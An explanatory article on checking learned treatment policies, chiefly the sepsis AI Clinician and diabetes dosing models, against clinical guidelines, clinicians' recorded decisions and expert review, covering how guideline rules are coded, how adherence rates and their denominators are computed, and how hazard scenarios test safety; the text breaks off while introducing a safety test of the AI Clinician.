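# Checking learned treatment policies against clinical guidelines and clinicians' decisions

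## Learned treatment policies and the standards they are compared with

A learned treatment policy is a program trained on data, usually the records of past patients, to recommend a treatment for a patient's current condition. Researchers have built such policies for drug doses in intensive care, ventilator settings, insulin and chemotherapy. They usually train and test the policies on records alone, so deciding whether to trust one requires comparing its recommendations with a clinical guideline, the decisions of the clinicians who treated those patients, or the opinions of experts who review the cases afresh. These comparisons measure different things, but it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another, or for proof that patients would do better.

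### Policies, states, actions and rewards

Most learned treatment policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which choices, over a sequence of decisions, bring the highest total reward. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, defines the field's terms clinically. The *state* is the program's summary of a patient's data, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, at one decision point. An *action* is one treatment choice at that point, such as a dose of a drug. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to good and bad events, such as survival at the end or a small improvement in a severity score along the way.

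A *treatment policy* is then a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s. The doctors in the records have a policy in this sense too, though nobody wrote it down. Researchers can estimate this *clinician policy* by counting:

π₀(a | s) = (decisions in state s at which clinicians chose a) ÷ (all decisions in state s)

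If the records hold 200 decisions in some state and clinicians gave a certain dose in 90 of them, the dose's probability under the clinician policy, π₀, is 0.45. This policy summarizes many decisions, and no single doctor need have followed it. If two doctors see equal numbers of patients in a state, and one always gives one treatment while the other always gives another, π₀ is 0.5 for each treatment.

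The program chooses among actions by estimating their long-run value. The *return* from a decision onward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards after each step and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count a little less. Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In each state, the learned policy recommends the action with the highest Q. This method relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the current state contains everything in the patient's history that is relevant to what happens next.

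A program that learned to treat patients by trial and error, as programs can learn board games, would have to give doses without any reason to expect them to help, just to see what followed. According to *ALPACA* (2026), a paper on simulated treatment of Alzheimer's disease, ethical and practical barriers to such experiments explain why medical reinforcement learning is mostly *offline*, meaning that the program learns from a fixed set of records. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid, points out that testing meets the same obstacle. Randomised trials do experiment on patients, but they typically compare two or three treatments between which doctors are undecided.

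Patient records don't show what would have happened under a treatment the clinician did not give, which makes it hard to learn a treatment policy from them. Sicker patients also tend to get more treatment, so a drug can look harmful because the people who received it were already more likely to die. Statisticians call this confounding. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, acknowledges that its recorded state only approximates the patient's real condition and may miss control of the infection's source, the choice of antibiotics and the clinician's judgement. It presents its policy as a source of hypotheses, not as a causal rule.

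### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for treating sepsis in adults. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, blood pressure drops and the organs get too little blood. Clinicians monitor the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). MAP is roughly the lower blood-pressure reading plus a third of the difference between the two readings, so 90 over 48 gives 48 + 14 = 62 mm Hg. Below about 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls as the pressure falls.

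In sepsis, two treatments are used to raise mean arterial pressure (MAP). Intravenous fluids fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, narrow them. Too much fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, and too much vasopressor can disturb the heart. In one trial, patients whose doctors aimed for a higher MAP had more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Doctors still rely largely on judgement to decide how much of each treatment a patient needs and when to move from one to the other, which is why sepsis attracted people who wanted to learn a policy from data.

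The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which used two American databases. The researchers trained their policy, the AI Clinician, on 80% of 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They kept 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units from a separate database, eRI, for the final test. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, earlier illnesses and the treatment given, in four-hour steps over at most 72 hours, or up to 18 decision points. A clustering algorithm then sorted these four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar readings. These groups are the states, along with two end states for death and discharge. The policy does not distinguish between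 patients in the same group.

Each action combines the total fluid given over the four hours with the highest vasopressor dose in that time. Each dose has five levels, making 25 possible actions. Level 1 is no drug, and the other four levels divide the nonzero doses in the records into quarters.

| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute, as norepinephrine) |
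|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

When the policy picks a level, it suggests the median dose in that level. The grid is coarse at high doses, where 600 mL and 3 L count as the same action.

The reward depends only on survival. The policy received +100 at the end of the sequence if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and −100 if the patient had died. The test database had no 90-day figures, so the researchers used death in hospital there. With γ at 0.99, late deaths count nearly as much as early ones; a death at the eighteenth step still counts as about −84 at the first. Without discounting, an action after which a share p of patients die has Q = 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p, so a Q of 60 corresponds to a mortality of 20%.

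The AI Clinician's reward does not include blood pressure, and critics objected to that. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improved short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation have sometimes led to worse survival. The choice is defensible, but it means the AI Clinician was not built to follow the guideline. If its recommendations do follow the guideline, that is because following it was associated with survival in the records, or because clinicians rarely did anything else.

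The records also limit what the policy can learn. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations. The training set held 13,666 admissions of roughly 14 steps each, or fewer than 200,000 decisions. That would be about ten per combination if they were spread evenly, which they were not. The researchers therefore discarded any transition they had seen fewer than five times and let the policy choose only among treatments that clinicians had given fairly often. Some recommended treatments were still uncommon. By the count in the 2019 reply, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

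In their 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest where the doses given matched the policy's, and they called the policy's decisions clinically interpretable. But they described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device", since they had evaluated it only on past patient records.

### The guideline, the recorded decision and the expert reviewer

Comparing a learned policy's recommendation with a guideline shows whether it fits what a panel concluded about patients of this kind after reviewing the research. The sepsis panel had 69 members from 23 countries, and each guideline recommendation needed the agreement of at least 80% of those voting. How far a guideline recommendation binds in an individual case depends on its grade.

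Guideline panels commonly use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence behind a recommendation and the recommendation's strength. Certainty has four levels, from high to very low. *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of stroke, another guideline that uses GRADE, defines high certainty as strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate; at very low certainty, any estimate of the effect is uncertain. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) explains that panels make a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The sepsis guideline uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones.

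The panel's advice on blood pressure and fluids includes examples of both. For adults in septic shock, it recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets (strong, moderate certainty) and remarks that a range of about 5 mm Hg around the target is reasonable in practice. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests 60 to 65 mm Hg (conditional, low certainty). It also suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight within the first three hours (conditional, low certainty), because the evidence comes from observational studies and no prospective study has compared different starting volumes. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine co-funded this guideline, but its own guideline has the wording *up to* 30 mL/kg, so a policy that stops at 25 mL/kg would meet only the European guideline.

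Strong recommendations usually rest on more certain evidence, but not always. Guyatt and colleagues hold that low-certainty evidence should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. The sepsis panel treated antibiotics for septic shock as one such exception. It strongly recommends giving them within an hour, despite evidence of very low certainty, because the risk of death is high and studies fairly consistently link earlier treatment with lower mortality.

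Prescott and colleagues say that clinicians should follow a conditional recommendation for most patients, while weighing the patient's values, the clinical circumstances and the available resources. They add that such recommendations are less suitable for rigid performance measures. This matters when scoring a policy, because 81 of the guideline's 129 statements are conditional recommendations and only 17 are strong ones (Prescott, Mohr and colleagues, 2026, *Executive Summary*). A policy needs a reason particular to the patient to depart from a strong recommendation, whereas departing from a conditional one may be what the panel intended.

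A policy can also be compared with the recorded decision, which shows whether the clinician treating the patient did the same thing. That clinician could examine the patient, talk to the family and watch the trend over hours. Much of this never reaches the database, and the reasons for a dose seldom do. Critics of Komorowski and colleagues had shown the record of a patient whose MAP stayed around 50 for more than ten hours while the clinicians barely raised the vasopressor dose. Taken at face value, that care is alarming. Komorowski and colleagues replied that something outside the data most probably explained it. A family's decision against further treatment, for example, would explain the record. For a related reason, the 2018 team had excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn, because their doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and a policy would learn the wrong thing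 from their decisions. When a policy disagrees with the record, then, the policy may be wrong, the clinician may have been wrong, or the clinician may have known something that the policy did not.

Expert review of a case tests whether competent clinicians, given the same data, would accept the recommendation. Reviewers can consider a combination of illnesses that no guideline covers, and they can accept several treatments where the record contains only one. The set of actions they accept in a given state is the *permitted set*, and it depends on who the reviewers are. The panel that wrote the sepsis guideline surveyed its own members about giving vasopressors through a vein in the arm or hand instead of a central line. About 87% do it at least occasionally. Of those, about 47% continue for up to six hours, 14% for up to 24 hours, and 28% set no limit. Some of these specialists would therefore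 accept a recommendation to continue for twelve hours, while others would reject it.

### Adherent, similar, explicable, beneficial

These comparisons can lead to four different claims about a recommendation. It is *adherent* if it satisfies the guideline rules that apply to the patient. It is *similar to past practice* if clinicians did the same in such patients. It is *explicable* if a clinician can find a medical reason for it that fits the patient's data. It is *beneficial* if patients who receive it do better than they otherwise would have, or at least *safe* if it does not expose them to serious avoidable harm. A reviewer can check adherence, similarity and explicability by reading the guideline and the records, but cannot settle benefit and safety this way because they depend on what happens to patients.

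The history of blood-pressure targets for older patients shows that these properties don't always occur together. The 65 trial compared a mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of 60 to 65 mmHg with usual care in 2,463 patients aged 65 or older. MAP averaged 67 mmHg in the lower-target group and 73 mmHg under usual care. After 90 days, 41.0% of the lower-target group and 43.8% of the usual-care group had died, a difference that could be due to chance. The guideline panel pooled the trials in this age group and found a relative risk of death of 0.89 with lower targets (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.98). In 2026 it added its suggestion of 60 to 65 mmHg.

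A policy that learned to keep older patients' mean arterial pressure at 73 mmHg, as their doctors did, would closely match past practice but would not adhere to the current guideline, and it may well lead to more deaths. A policy that kept their pressure at 62 would differ noticeably from the records. It would have failed an adherence check in 2021, when the guideline called for 65 or higher, but it would pass one today because the guideline panel has learned more, even though the patients haven't changed.

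A recommendation can also be easy to explain without benefiting the patient. If a patient's urine output falls and the policy recommends a large fluid bolus, any doctor can explain why. Yet Komorowski and colleagues give this habit as an example of poor judgement. They write that clinicians often use excessive boluses to improve blood pressure and urine output, although the fluid may later harm organs and survival, and that experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good".

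In the opposite case, a recommendation helps even though it is unusual and hard to explain. This case makes checks harder to design, because finding such recommendations is a large part of the reason for learning a policy. The AI Clinician's designers hoped to find, among treatments that doctors already gave, better choices than the usual one. A check that counts every disagreement with doctors as an error would reject those choices along with the mistakes, but a check that accepts disagreements because the policy might be right would let the mistakes through.

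### One patient, three verdicts

In an invented case, an 80 kg woman of 72 with long-standing high blood pressure and heart failure has septic shock from pneumonia. She has had 2.4 litres of fluid (30 mL/kg) and is on norepinephrine at 0.18 µg/kg/min. Her blood pressure is 90/48 mmHg, a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 62 mmHg. Her urine output is falling, and her blood lactate is still raised, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. A learned policy recommends vasopressor level 4 and no fluid for the next four hours. In this example, that vasopressor dose would bring her MAP to about 80 mmHg.

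The recommendation fails when checked against the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). A MAP of 62 is within the 60 to 65 mm Hg range the panel suggests at her age, and within 5 mm Hg of the general target of 65, so there is no reason to give more norepinephrine. A MAP of 80 is far outside both ranges. Leaving out fluid is not a fault, because the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach for patients who remain short of blood flow after the first 30 mL/kg.

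Her doctor raised the norepinephrine to 0.35 and gave 500 mL of fluid, both of which are level 4. The policy matches her doctor's decision on the vasopressor but not on the fluid. Whether that counts as agreement depends on whether one scores the two drugs separately or as a pair.

Three intensive care specialists then review the case and accept the policy's recommendation unchanged. They don't want to give more fluid to a woman whose heart is failing. They also want a higher blood pressure than the guideline panel does, because her body is used to higher pressure. Evidence from a trial that compared a target of 65–70 with one of 80–85 supports the higher target. Among patients with chronic high blood pressure, the share who needed dialysis or similar kidney support was 10.5 percentage points lower at the higher target.

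The recommendation is therefore explicable, not adherent, and half similar to what her doctor did. It is unclear whether it would help her. The specialists' reason is respectable, but it comes from a subgroup of a trial that found no difference in deaths overall, and a later trial in 518 patients aged 65 or older found higher mortality with a target of 80–85. Even if the record showed that she went home after three weeks, we could not tell from her recovery how she would have fared on norepinephrine without fluid, because she was also given 500 mL of fluid.

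## Writing guideline recommendations as rules and counting adherence

A reader with the guideline and a chart can check one recommendation, as in the case of the 72-year-old woman. A test set holds many thousands, so a computer has to check them. Somebody must first translate the guideline's sentences into conditions on recorded variables, and this step requires most of the judgement.

In *Lung Cancer Assistant*, Sesen, Peake and colleagues (2014) describe a program they built to advise hospital teams on lung cancer, using 84 treatment rules from four British, European and American guidelines. Many rules depended on words such as "operable", which the clinicians on the project had to interpret. The database lacked several of the factors that determine whether a patient is operable, so the team instead used a score of how well the patient copes with daily life and whether the patient had heart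 or vascular disease. Under one British rule, giving chemotherapy and radiotherapy together is preferable to giving one after the other if the patient is "fit enough". Mostly because of this rule, the program recommended giving them together for 146 patients whose doctors had chosen to give one after the other. The rule had no clear criterion for fitness, and some of those doctors may have judged their patients too frail for the combined treatment.

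### From a recommendation to a rule

Only recommendations about something the policy controls are worth coding. A policy that sets fluid and vasopressor doses cannot follow or break the advice on blood cultures. The sepsis panel's "in our practice" notes are not worth coding either, because Prescott and colleagues describe them as a record of what panelists do, not as guidance. The suggestion on initial fluids is a good candidate for coding because it specifies a dose and a deadline.

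| Part of the rule | In the 2026 sepsis guideline | What a coder can use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with septic shock, or with signs that sepsis has reduced blood flow to the tissues | Age, blood pressure, lactate |
| Action | At least 30 mL/kg of intravenous crystalloid (a salt solution) | Fluid volumes, and fluid type if the data include it |
| Weight | Actual weight; adjusted or ideal weight if body mass index is over 30 | Weight, height, sex |
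| Time window | The first three hours | Time stamps, and a starting point the coder must choose |
| Exceptions | Individual characteristics and context | Diagnoses, but no field for clinical judgement |
| Strength | Conditional, low certainty | A label that stays with the rule |

Coding the first row requires decisions. The panel's signs of poor blood flow include a MAP below 65 mm Hg, a systolic pressure below 90, a systolic pressure well below the patient's usual one, and raised lactate. An intensive care database may not include the patient's usual pressure. The traditional lactate threshold for giving fluid was 4 mmol/L, but the panel wants clinicians to consider fluid between 2 and 4 as well. A coder can write a narrow rule that starts at 4 and a broad one that starts above 2, and report both results.

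Fluid type matters because the panel recommends crystalloids and, on high-certainty evidence, recommends against starches. If a policy's action specifies only total fluid, the two can't be distinguished.

Weight seems trivial until the patient is obese. For someone 1.7 m tall who weighs 120 kg, 30 mL per kilogram of actual weight is 3.6 litres, while the guideline's own table has 2.7. The table uses an adjusted weight, and the note beneath it misprints the formula, with adjusted weight on both sides. The usual version is:

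adjusted weight = ideal weight + 0.4 × (actual weight − ideal weight)

With the ideal weight for a man, which the table uses, this gives about 2.6 litres, close to the printed 2.7. A programmer who copied the note literally would get about 2.4.

The panel does not define when the three hours begin. Clinicians would presumably count from when they recognised sepsis. Researchers who have only the records must infer an onset, perhaps from the first abnormal reading, and moving that onset by an hour can change a case from adherent to non-adherent. Deadlines also change between editions. According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a 2026 review of early sepsis care, the current guideline sets timing separately for each intervention, whereas the 2018 bundle allowed one hour for all of them. Researchers who reuse old code for the fluid rule may be applying a deadline that isn't in the current guideline.

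Exceptions are the hardest part to write down. The panel asks clinicians to consider the individual patient but lists no diagnosis that cancels the suggestion. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis in which patients who did not get 30 mL/kg within three hours had higher odds of dying in hospital. This held even for patients with heart failure, the obvious candidates for an exception. The analysis is observational, so it can't settle whether they should be exempt, but a coder who exempts them is adding a personal opinion to the rule. It is better to score these patients and report them separately.

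### Permitted sets, gaps and conflicts

With the rule written, each state gets its permitted set. Let w be the dosing weight in kilograms and V the volume in millilitres that the patient has already received. The fluid rule then permits every action a for which

V + fluid volume in a ≥ 30w by the end of the third hour.

A man of 50 who weighs 80 kg, is 1.75 m tall and has a lactate of 4.6 needs 2,400 mL of fluid. If he got 900 mL in the first hour, the permitted set contains every action that gives him at least 1,500 mL over the next two hours, whatever the vasopressor dose.

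Six litres would also pass, since the recommendation has no upper limit. In their reasoning, Prescott and colleagues put fluid-related harm mostly above 50 mL/kg, which is 4 litres for this man. A ceiling there would be sensible, but it would be the coder's addition and should have its own score. (Extreme combinations of patient and dose call for a separate test with hazard scenarios.)

A second recommendation can narrow the set. For patients with low blood pressure, the panel suggests giving fluid first, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low, though the certainty of the evidence is very low. Starting both at once may be right in unstable shock, which the panel wants clinicians to recognise by physical examination (mottled skin, an ashen look, confusion). If the database doesn't record the skin's appearance, the coded rule will count a policy as non-adherent when it starts both at once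 in a patient with mottled skin, even if the panel would do the same.

Blood-pressure targets raise a different problem, because a target is a result and the policy outputs a dose. Predicting the pressure a dose will produce requires a model of the patient, which can be wrong. A cruder rule restricts only the direction of dose changes. Under the general target of 65, with its margin of 5, a policy should not lower the vasopressor dose when MAP is below 60 or raise it when MAP is above 70. Between those values the rule allows any change, so decisions there can't be used to measure adherence.

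A coder should also mark states in which the guideline leaves the choice open as having no binding rule, and report how many there are. For example, the panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against methylene blue, a rescue drug for stubborn shock, and it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to fluids after the first 30 mL/kg. If such states aren't marked, a gap in the guidelines can be mistaken for an error by the doctors or the program. In Sesen and colleagues' study, some patients had chemotherapy before surgery, which doctors at the time used only in clinical trials. The program never recommended it because no guideline rule did, so its agreement with the doctors on those patients was zero.

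Recommendations can also conflict. For a 70-year-old in septic shock, the strong recommendation with its margin allows a MAP of 60 to 70, while the conditional one for older patients suggests 60 to 65. A policy that aims for 68 satisfies only the first. Because the ranges overlap, the coder can use the narrower one, which the panel wrote for this age group, and record that choice. The international "at least 30 mL/kg" and the European "up to 30 mL/kg" overlap only at exactly 30. If two rules don't overlap, every action breaks at least one of them, so the coder should leave the state out of the score and list the conflict for clinicians to resolve.

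### What dose levels and four-hour steps hide

So far the policy's output has been a volume over a known time, but the AI Clinician outputs a dose level for a four-hour step, which makes the fluid rule hard to check. For the 80 kg man at the start of his treatment, fluid level 4 (180–530 mL) fails. Level 5, anything over 530 mL, includes both doses that fail and doses that pass. The checker could use the policy's median dose for that level. But if that median is below 2,400 mL, none of the policy's 25 actions can satisfy the rule in a single step, and a low score would reflect the available doses rather than what the policy learned.

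Vasopressor levels are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 55 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min, and the policy recommends level 3, which covers 0.08 to 0.22 µg/kg/min. That recommendation could mean raising or lowering the dose.

Averaging also hides changes in the patient's condition. If MAP is 50 for one hour and 70 for the next three, the average is (50 + 3 × 70) ÷ 4 = 65, which is the target. A policy that receives only the average has no basis for treating the hour at 50, and a checker that uses the same average won't flag the missing treatment. Step boundaries can also split the three-hour fluid window. If shock begins two hours into a step, the window covers the second half of that step and the first hour of the next, and the fluid totals recorded for the two steps don't show how much was given inside the window.

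Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested whether the length of the time step matters. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list, ten had used only four-hour steps. They divided the same 18,377 intensive care stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours, scaled the fluid levels to the step length, and trained policies by the same procedure each time. To compare the results fairly, they also tested each policy on data divided into the other step lengths. They scored the policies by estimated survival, on a scale where the clinicians' result was 94.1 out of 100.

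When training used a fixed estimate of the clinician policy, policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall and were the most stable. On hourly data they scored 95.8 and 96.3, against 93.3 for the eight-hour policy. The four-hour policy scored 97.6, but that score had an effective sample of about 26 patients, compared with nearly 50 for the others. The uncertainty ranges overlap. When Sun and Tang trained with a neural network's estimate of the clinician policy, the eight-hour policy scored highest on hourly data, though with an effective sample of only 16. The study is therefore decent evidence that step length changes what a policy learns, but weak evidence that any particular length is best.

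Sun and Tang did not measure guideline adherence, but their hourly steps divide a three-hour window into exactly three steps, at least if the clock starts on a step boundary. The dose levels are still a problem. At hourly steps, their top fluid level is 500 mL or more, so three hours at that level guarantee only 1,500 mL. That is enough to prove adherence for a patient of 50 kg or less, but not to determine whether our 80 kg man received enough fluid. Checking a rule like this one with shorter steps also requires finer dose levels or an upper limit on the top level.

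Converting between step lengths can also create false results. To test an hourly policy on four-hour data, Sun and Tang had to repeat its first action over all four hours, because the data contained no intermediate states for the policy to respond to. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in an adherence check it would make a policy that gives a litre and then reassesses look like one that gives four litres without reassessing. The sepsis panel asks for frequent reassessment, so a checker should score a policy at the step length at which it would run.

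### The adherence rate and its denominator

The guideline adherence rate for a rule is

A = (decisions to which the rule applies and whose recommendation is in the permitted set) ÷ (decisions to which the rule applies)

If the policy gives probabilities instead of a single recommendation, each applicable decision adds the policy's total probability for permitted actions to the numerator.

The denominator must exclude decisions the rule doesn't cover, because the policy can't break the rule there. In a simplified example, 1,000 patients with septic shock have 18 decision points each, and the first covers the whole fluid window, so the rule applies once per patient. If the policy recommends enough fluid for 600 patients, its adherence rate is 60%. An analyst who divides by all 18,000 decisions and counts the 17,000 irrelevant ones as satisfied gets 17,600 ÷ 18,000 = 97.8%. By that method, a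 policy that gave every patient too little fluid would still score 94.4%.

If the rule applies to a share p of all decisions and the policy's true adherence rate is A, the inflated figure is 1 − p(1 − A). The less often the rule applies, the closer this figure is to 100%, regardless of what the policy does. The inflated figure also hides differences between policies. When p is 1 in 18, policies with true rates of 60% and 90% have inflated figures of 97.8% and 99.4%.

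When the data cannot show whether some decisions follow a rule, the adherence rate should be reported as a range. If 450 of the 1,000 recommendations clearly pass, 250 clearly fail and 300 cannot be judged because they fall in an open-ended dose level, the rate is between 45% and 75%. Each rule should also have its own rate. A blood-pressure rule may apply at a dozen steps per patient and the fluid rule at one, so a pooled rate would mostly reflect adherence to the blood-pressure rule. Separate rates also keep strong guideline recommendations apart from conditional ones.

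Rules about running totals have another weakness, which changing the denominator cannot fix. The states in the records result from what clinicians did, not from what the policy recommended. Suppose the clinician gave the 80 kg man 1,500 mL in the first hour, while an hourly policy recommended 500 mL. The policy's second recommendation is then based on the state of a man who has improved after receiving 1,500 mL, so it is small. The policy's recommendations add up to far less than 2,400 mL, but it might have recommended much more in the second hour if he had received only 500 mL. Adding the policy's later doses to the clinician's early ones does not solve the problem, because it counts the clinician's fluid as the policy's. Records can be used to check each step's recommendation in the state that the clinicians had produced, but testing whether a policy would reach a three-hour total on its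 own requires a simulator or a prospective study.

### Two measures from diabetes care

In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) applied rule-based scores to 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the policy chose among 13 options: keep, raise or lower the current doses, or start a drug from one of ten groups. The aim was to bring HbA1c, a blood test of average glucose over the past few months, down to 7% while avoiding dangerously low glucose and complications.

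The *appropriate intensification rate* is the share of visits with HbA1c above 7% at which the policy recommends a higher dose or a new drug. The denominator correctly excludes visits at or below 7%. Clinicians intensified treatment at 40.3% of the visits above 7%. A policy trained with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, recommended intensification at 37.8%. A policy trained with a double deep Q-network, which has no such penalty, recommended it at 97.5%.

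The last figure is weak evidence that the policy chooses treatment well, because the formula counts any intensification as appropriate, whether HbA1c is 7.1% or 11% and whichever drug the policy adds. A policy that always raised the dose would score 100%. Nambiar and colleagues suspect that many of the clinicians' "no change" decisions came from clinical inertia, the failure to step up treatment for lack of time or expertise. They may be right, but the rate doesn't show whether a decision came from inertia or from a good reason to wait.

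Their *constraint satisfaction rate* covers four prohibitions, two of which depend on eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood (in mL/min/1.73 m²). Each prohibition removes one option, so at least nine options are always permitted and the rules can never conflict.

| The policy must not start | when | Clinicians | Conservative Q-learning | Double deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
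| metformin | eGFR is below 30 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| an SGLT2 inhibitor | eGFR is below 45 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 88.1% |
| a GLP-1 drug | the patient has had pancreatitis | 100.0% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| a sulphonylurea | the patient is over 70 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% |

Adherence rates around 90% mean little without baselines for comparison, because each rule prohibits only one of the 13 options. A policy that picked options at random would satisfy each rule 12 times in 13, or 92.3% of the time. The double deep Q-network did worse than that on both kidney rules. A policy that never started a new drug would satisfy all four rules every time.

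A rule can also miss cases that the original advice was meant to cover. The metformin rule forbids only *starting* metformin when eGFR is below 30. If a patient already taking metformin falls below that level and the policy recommends a higher dose of the current drugs, the recommendation still counts as adherent.

Nambiar and colleagues define the rate in words as a share of the visits to which the rule applies, but their printed formula divides by all visits. Their results fit the definition in words. If 94.3% for the pancreatitis rule were a share of all visits, at least 5.7% of visits would have to be by patients with a history of pancreatitis, which seems far too many. The printed formula would give rates close to 100% for almost any policy.

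Later work has applied these measures to sepsis. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) report an appropriate intensification rate, which counts escalation when the patient's physiological state gets worse. The policy with the highest rate of their eight, 49.6%, changed vasopressor doses from step to step almost 12 times as much as clinicians did, and fluid doses about 76 times as much, which no clinician would accept. Their preferred policy scored 44.8%, with dose changes close to the clinicians'. As in diabetes, the rate rewards escalation, so it should be paired with a measure that penalises too much of it.

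### Scoring a finished policy or building the rules in

All the rates in the diabetes table describe policies that were not given the rules, so they show what the policies learned without them. The conservative policy learned to avoid metformin in kidney failure because clinicians avoided it, and its high scores reflect this. These scores are not independent of the policy's resemblance to past practice, since both come from imitating the same clinicians.

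Nambiar and colleagues also tried enforcing the rules. After training, they restricted the policy to the permitted set and had it recommend the permitted action with the highest estimated value:

recommended action = the a in P(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

where P(s) is the permitted set in state s. The constraint satisfaction rate is now 100% by construction. For the conservative policy little else changed, because it had seldom broken the rules. Its intensification rate went from 37.8% to 37.4%. For a patient, the restriction is plainly a good thing. As evidence about the policy, the 100% shows only that the filter works. The informative numbers are the rate before filtering and the share of decisions that the filter changed. A policy that needs correction at one applicable visit in ten has learned something wrong about those patients, and the error may also affect choices that no rule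 covers.

Yan and colleagues built their limits into training, requiring the policy to keep oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) at 92% or more and urine output at 0.5 mL/kg per hour or more. These limits apply to the patient's condition, not the dose, and training enforces them only on average, by capping the expected total of violations. An individual patient can therefore still fall below them, so this method, unlike a filter on actions, doesn't guarantee a perfect adherence score.

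Yan and colleagues then assessed safety by simulating courses of illness from the records and counting how often patients fell below the same two limits. Relative to standard care, their preferred policy reduced low urine output the most and low oxygen the second most. But they had trained the policy to avoid these violations, so the count mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, inside a simulation that may be wrong about real patients. Their results for a policy trained without the two limits are more informative. That policy was constrained only to stay close to the states and treatments in the records, yet it also reduced both kinds of violation.

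Limits built into training also preserve the coder's reading of the guideline, even where that reading later turns out to be too strict. The panel behind the current sepsis recommendations, as the Society of Critical Care Medicine lists them, accepts either higher or lower oxygen targets. The lower targets in most of the trials were around 90–93%, so a patient at 91% is within that range but counts as unsafe under the 92% limit. Scoring the policy on the same limit would not reveal that the limit is too strict.

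A developer who wants both the protection and the evidence can divide the rules before training, building some into the policy and keeping the rest for testing. The test rules must differ in substance from those used in training. If training enforces a MAP of at least 60, testing for a MAP below 58 repeats that rule, but testing whether the policy gives enough fluid in the first three hours could still produce a result its designers didn't expect.

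## Testing the policy in situations known to be dangerous

Guidelines often give no exact dose for a patient's condition, and then there is no rule to code. Doctors may still agree that certain choices would be dangerous. If a patient's blood pressure is far too low, giving no treatment is usually a mistake, even if nobody can say which dose is best. Experts can write such choices down before anyone looks at the policy's output. Each *hazard scenario* combines a patient condition with actions that the experts consider dangerous in that condition, so a computer can count how often it occurs:

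hazard rate = (decisions where the condition holds and the action is one of the dangerous ones) ÷ (decisions where the condition holds)

An analyst calculates this rate twice over the same decisions, once with the doses clinicians gave and once with the doses the policy recommends.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, identified hazards with a method that safety engineers use for computer systems. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers considered how giving a vasopressor could go wrong under each of five guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect). They identified six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change between two doses, and a delay. They listed no hazard under "early" because researchers are still studying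 whether to start vasopressors sooner. A scenario test therefore covers only the mistakes that experts agree on, and a policy that starts the drug too soon would pass a test based on these six hazards.

### The AI Clinician in four scenarios

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician in this way. The team included Komorowski and other designers of the original policy. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, and applied them to 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether the patient has too little or too much fluid.

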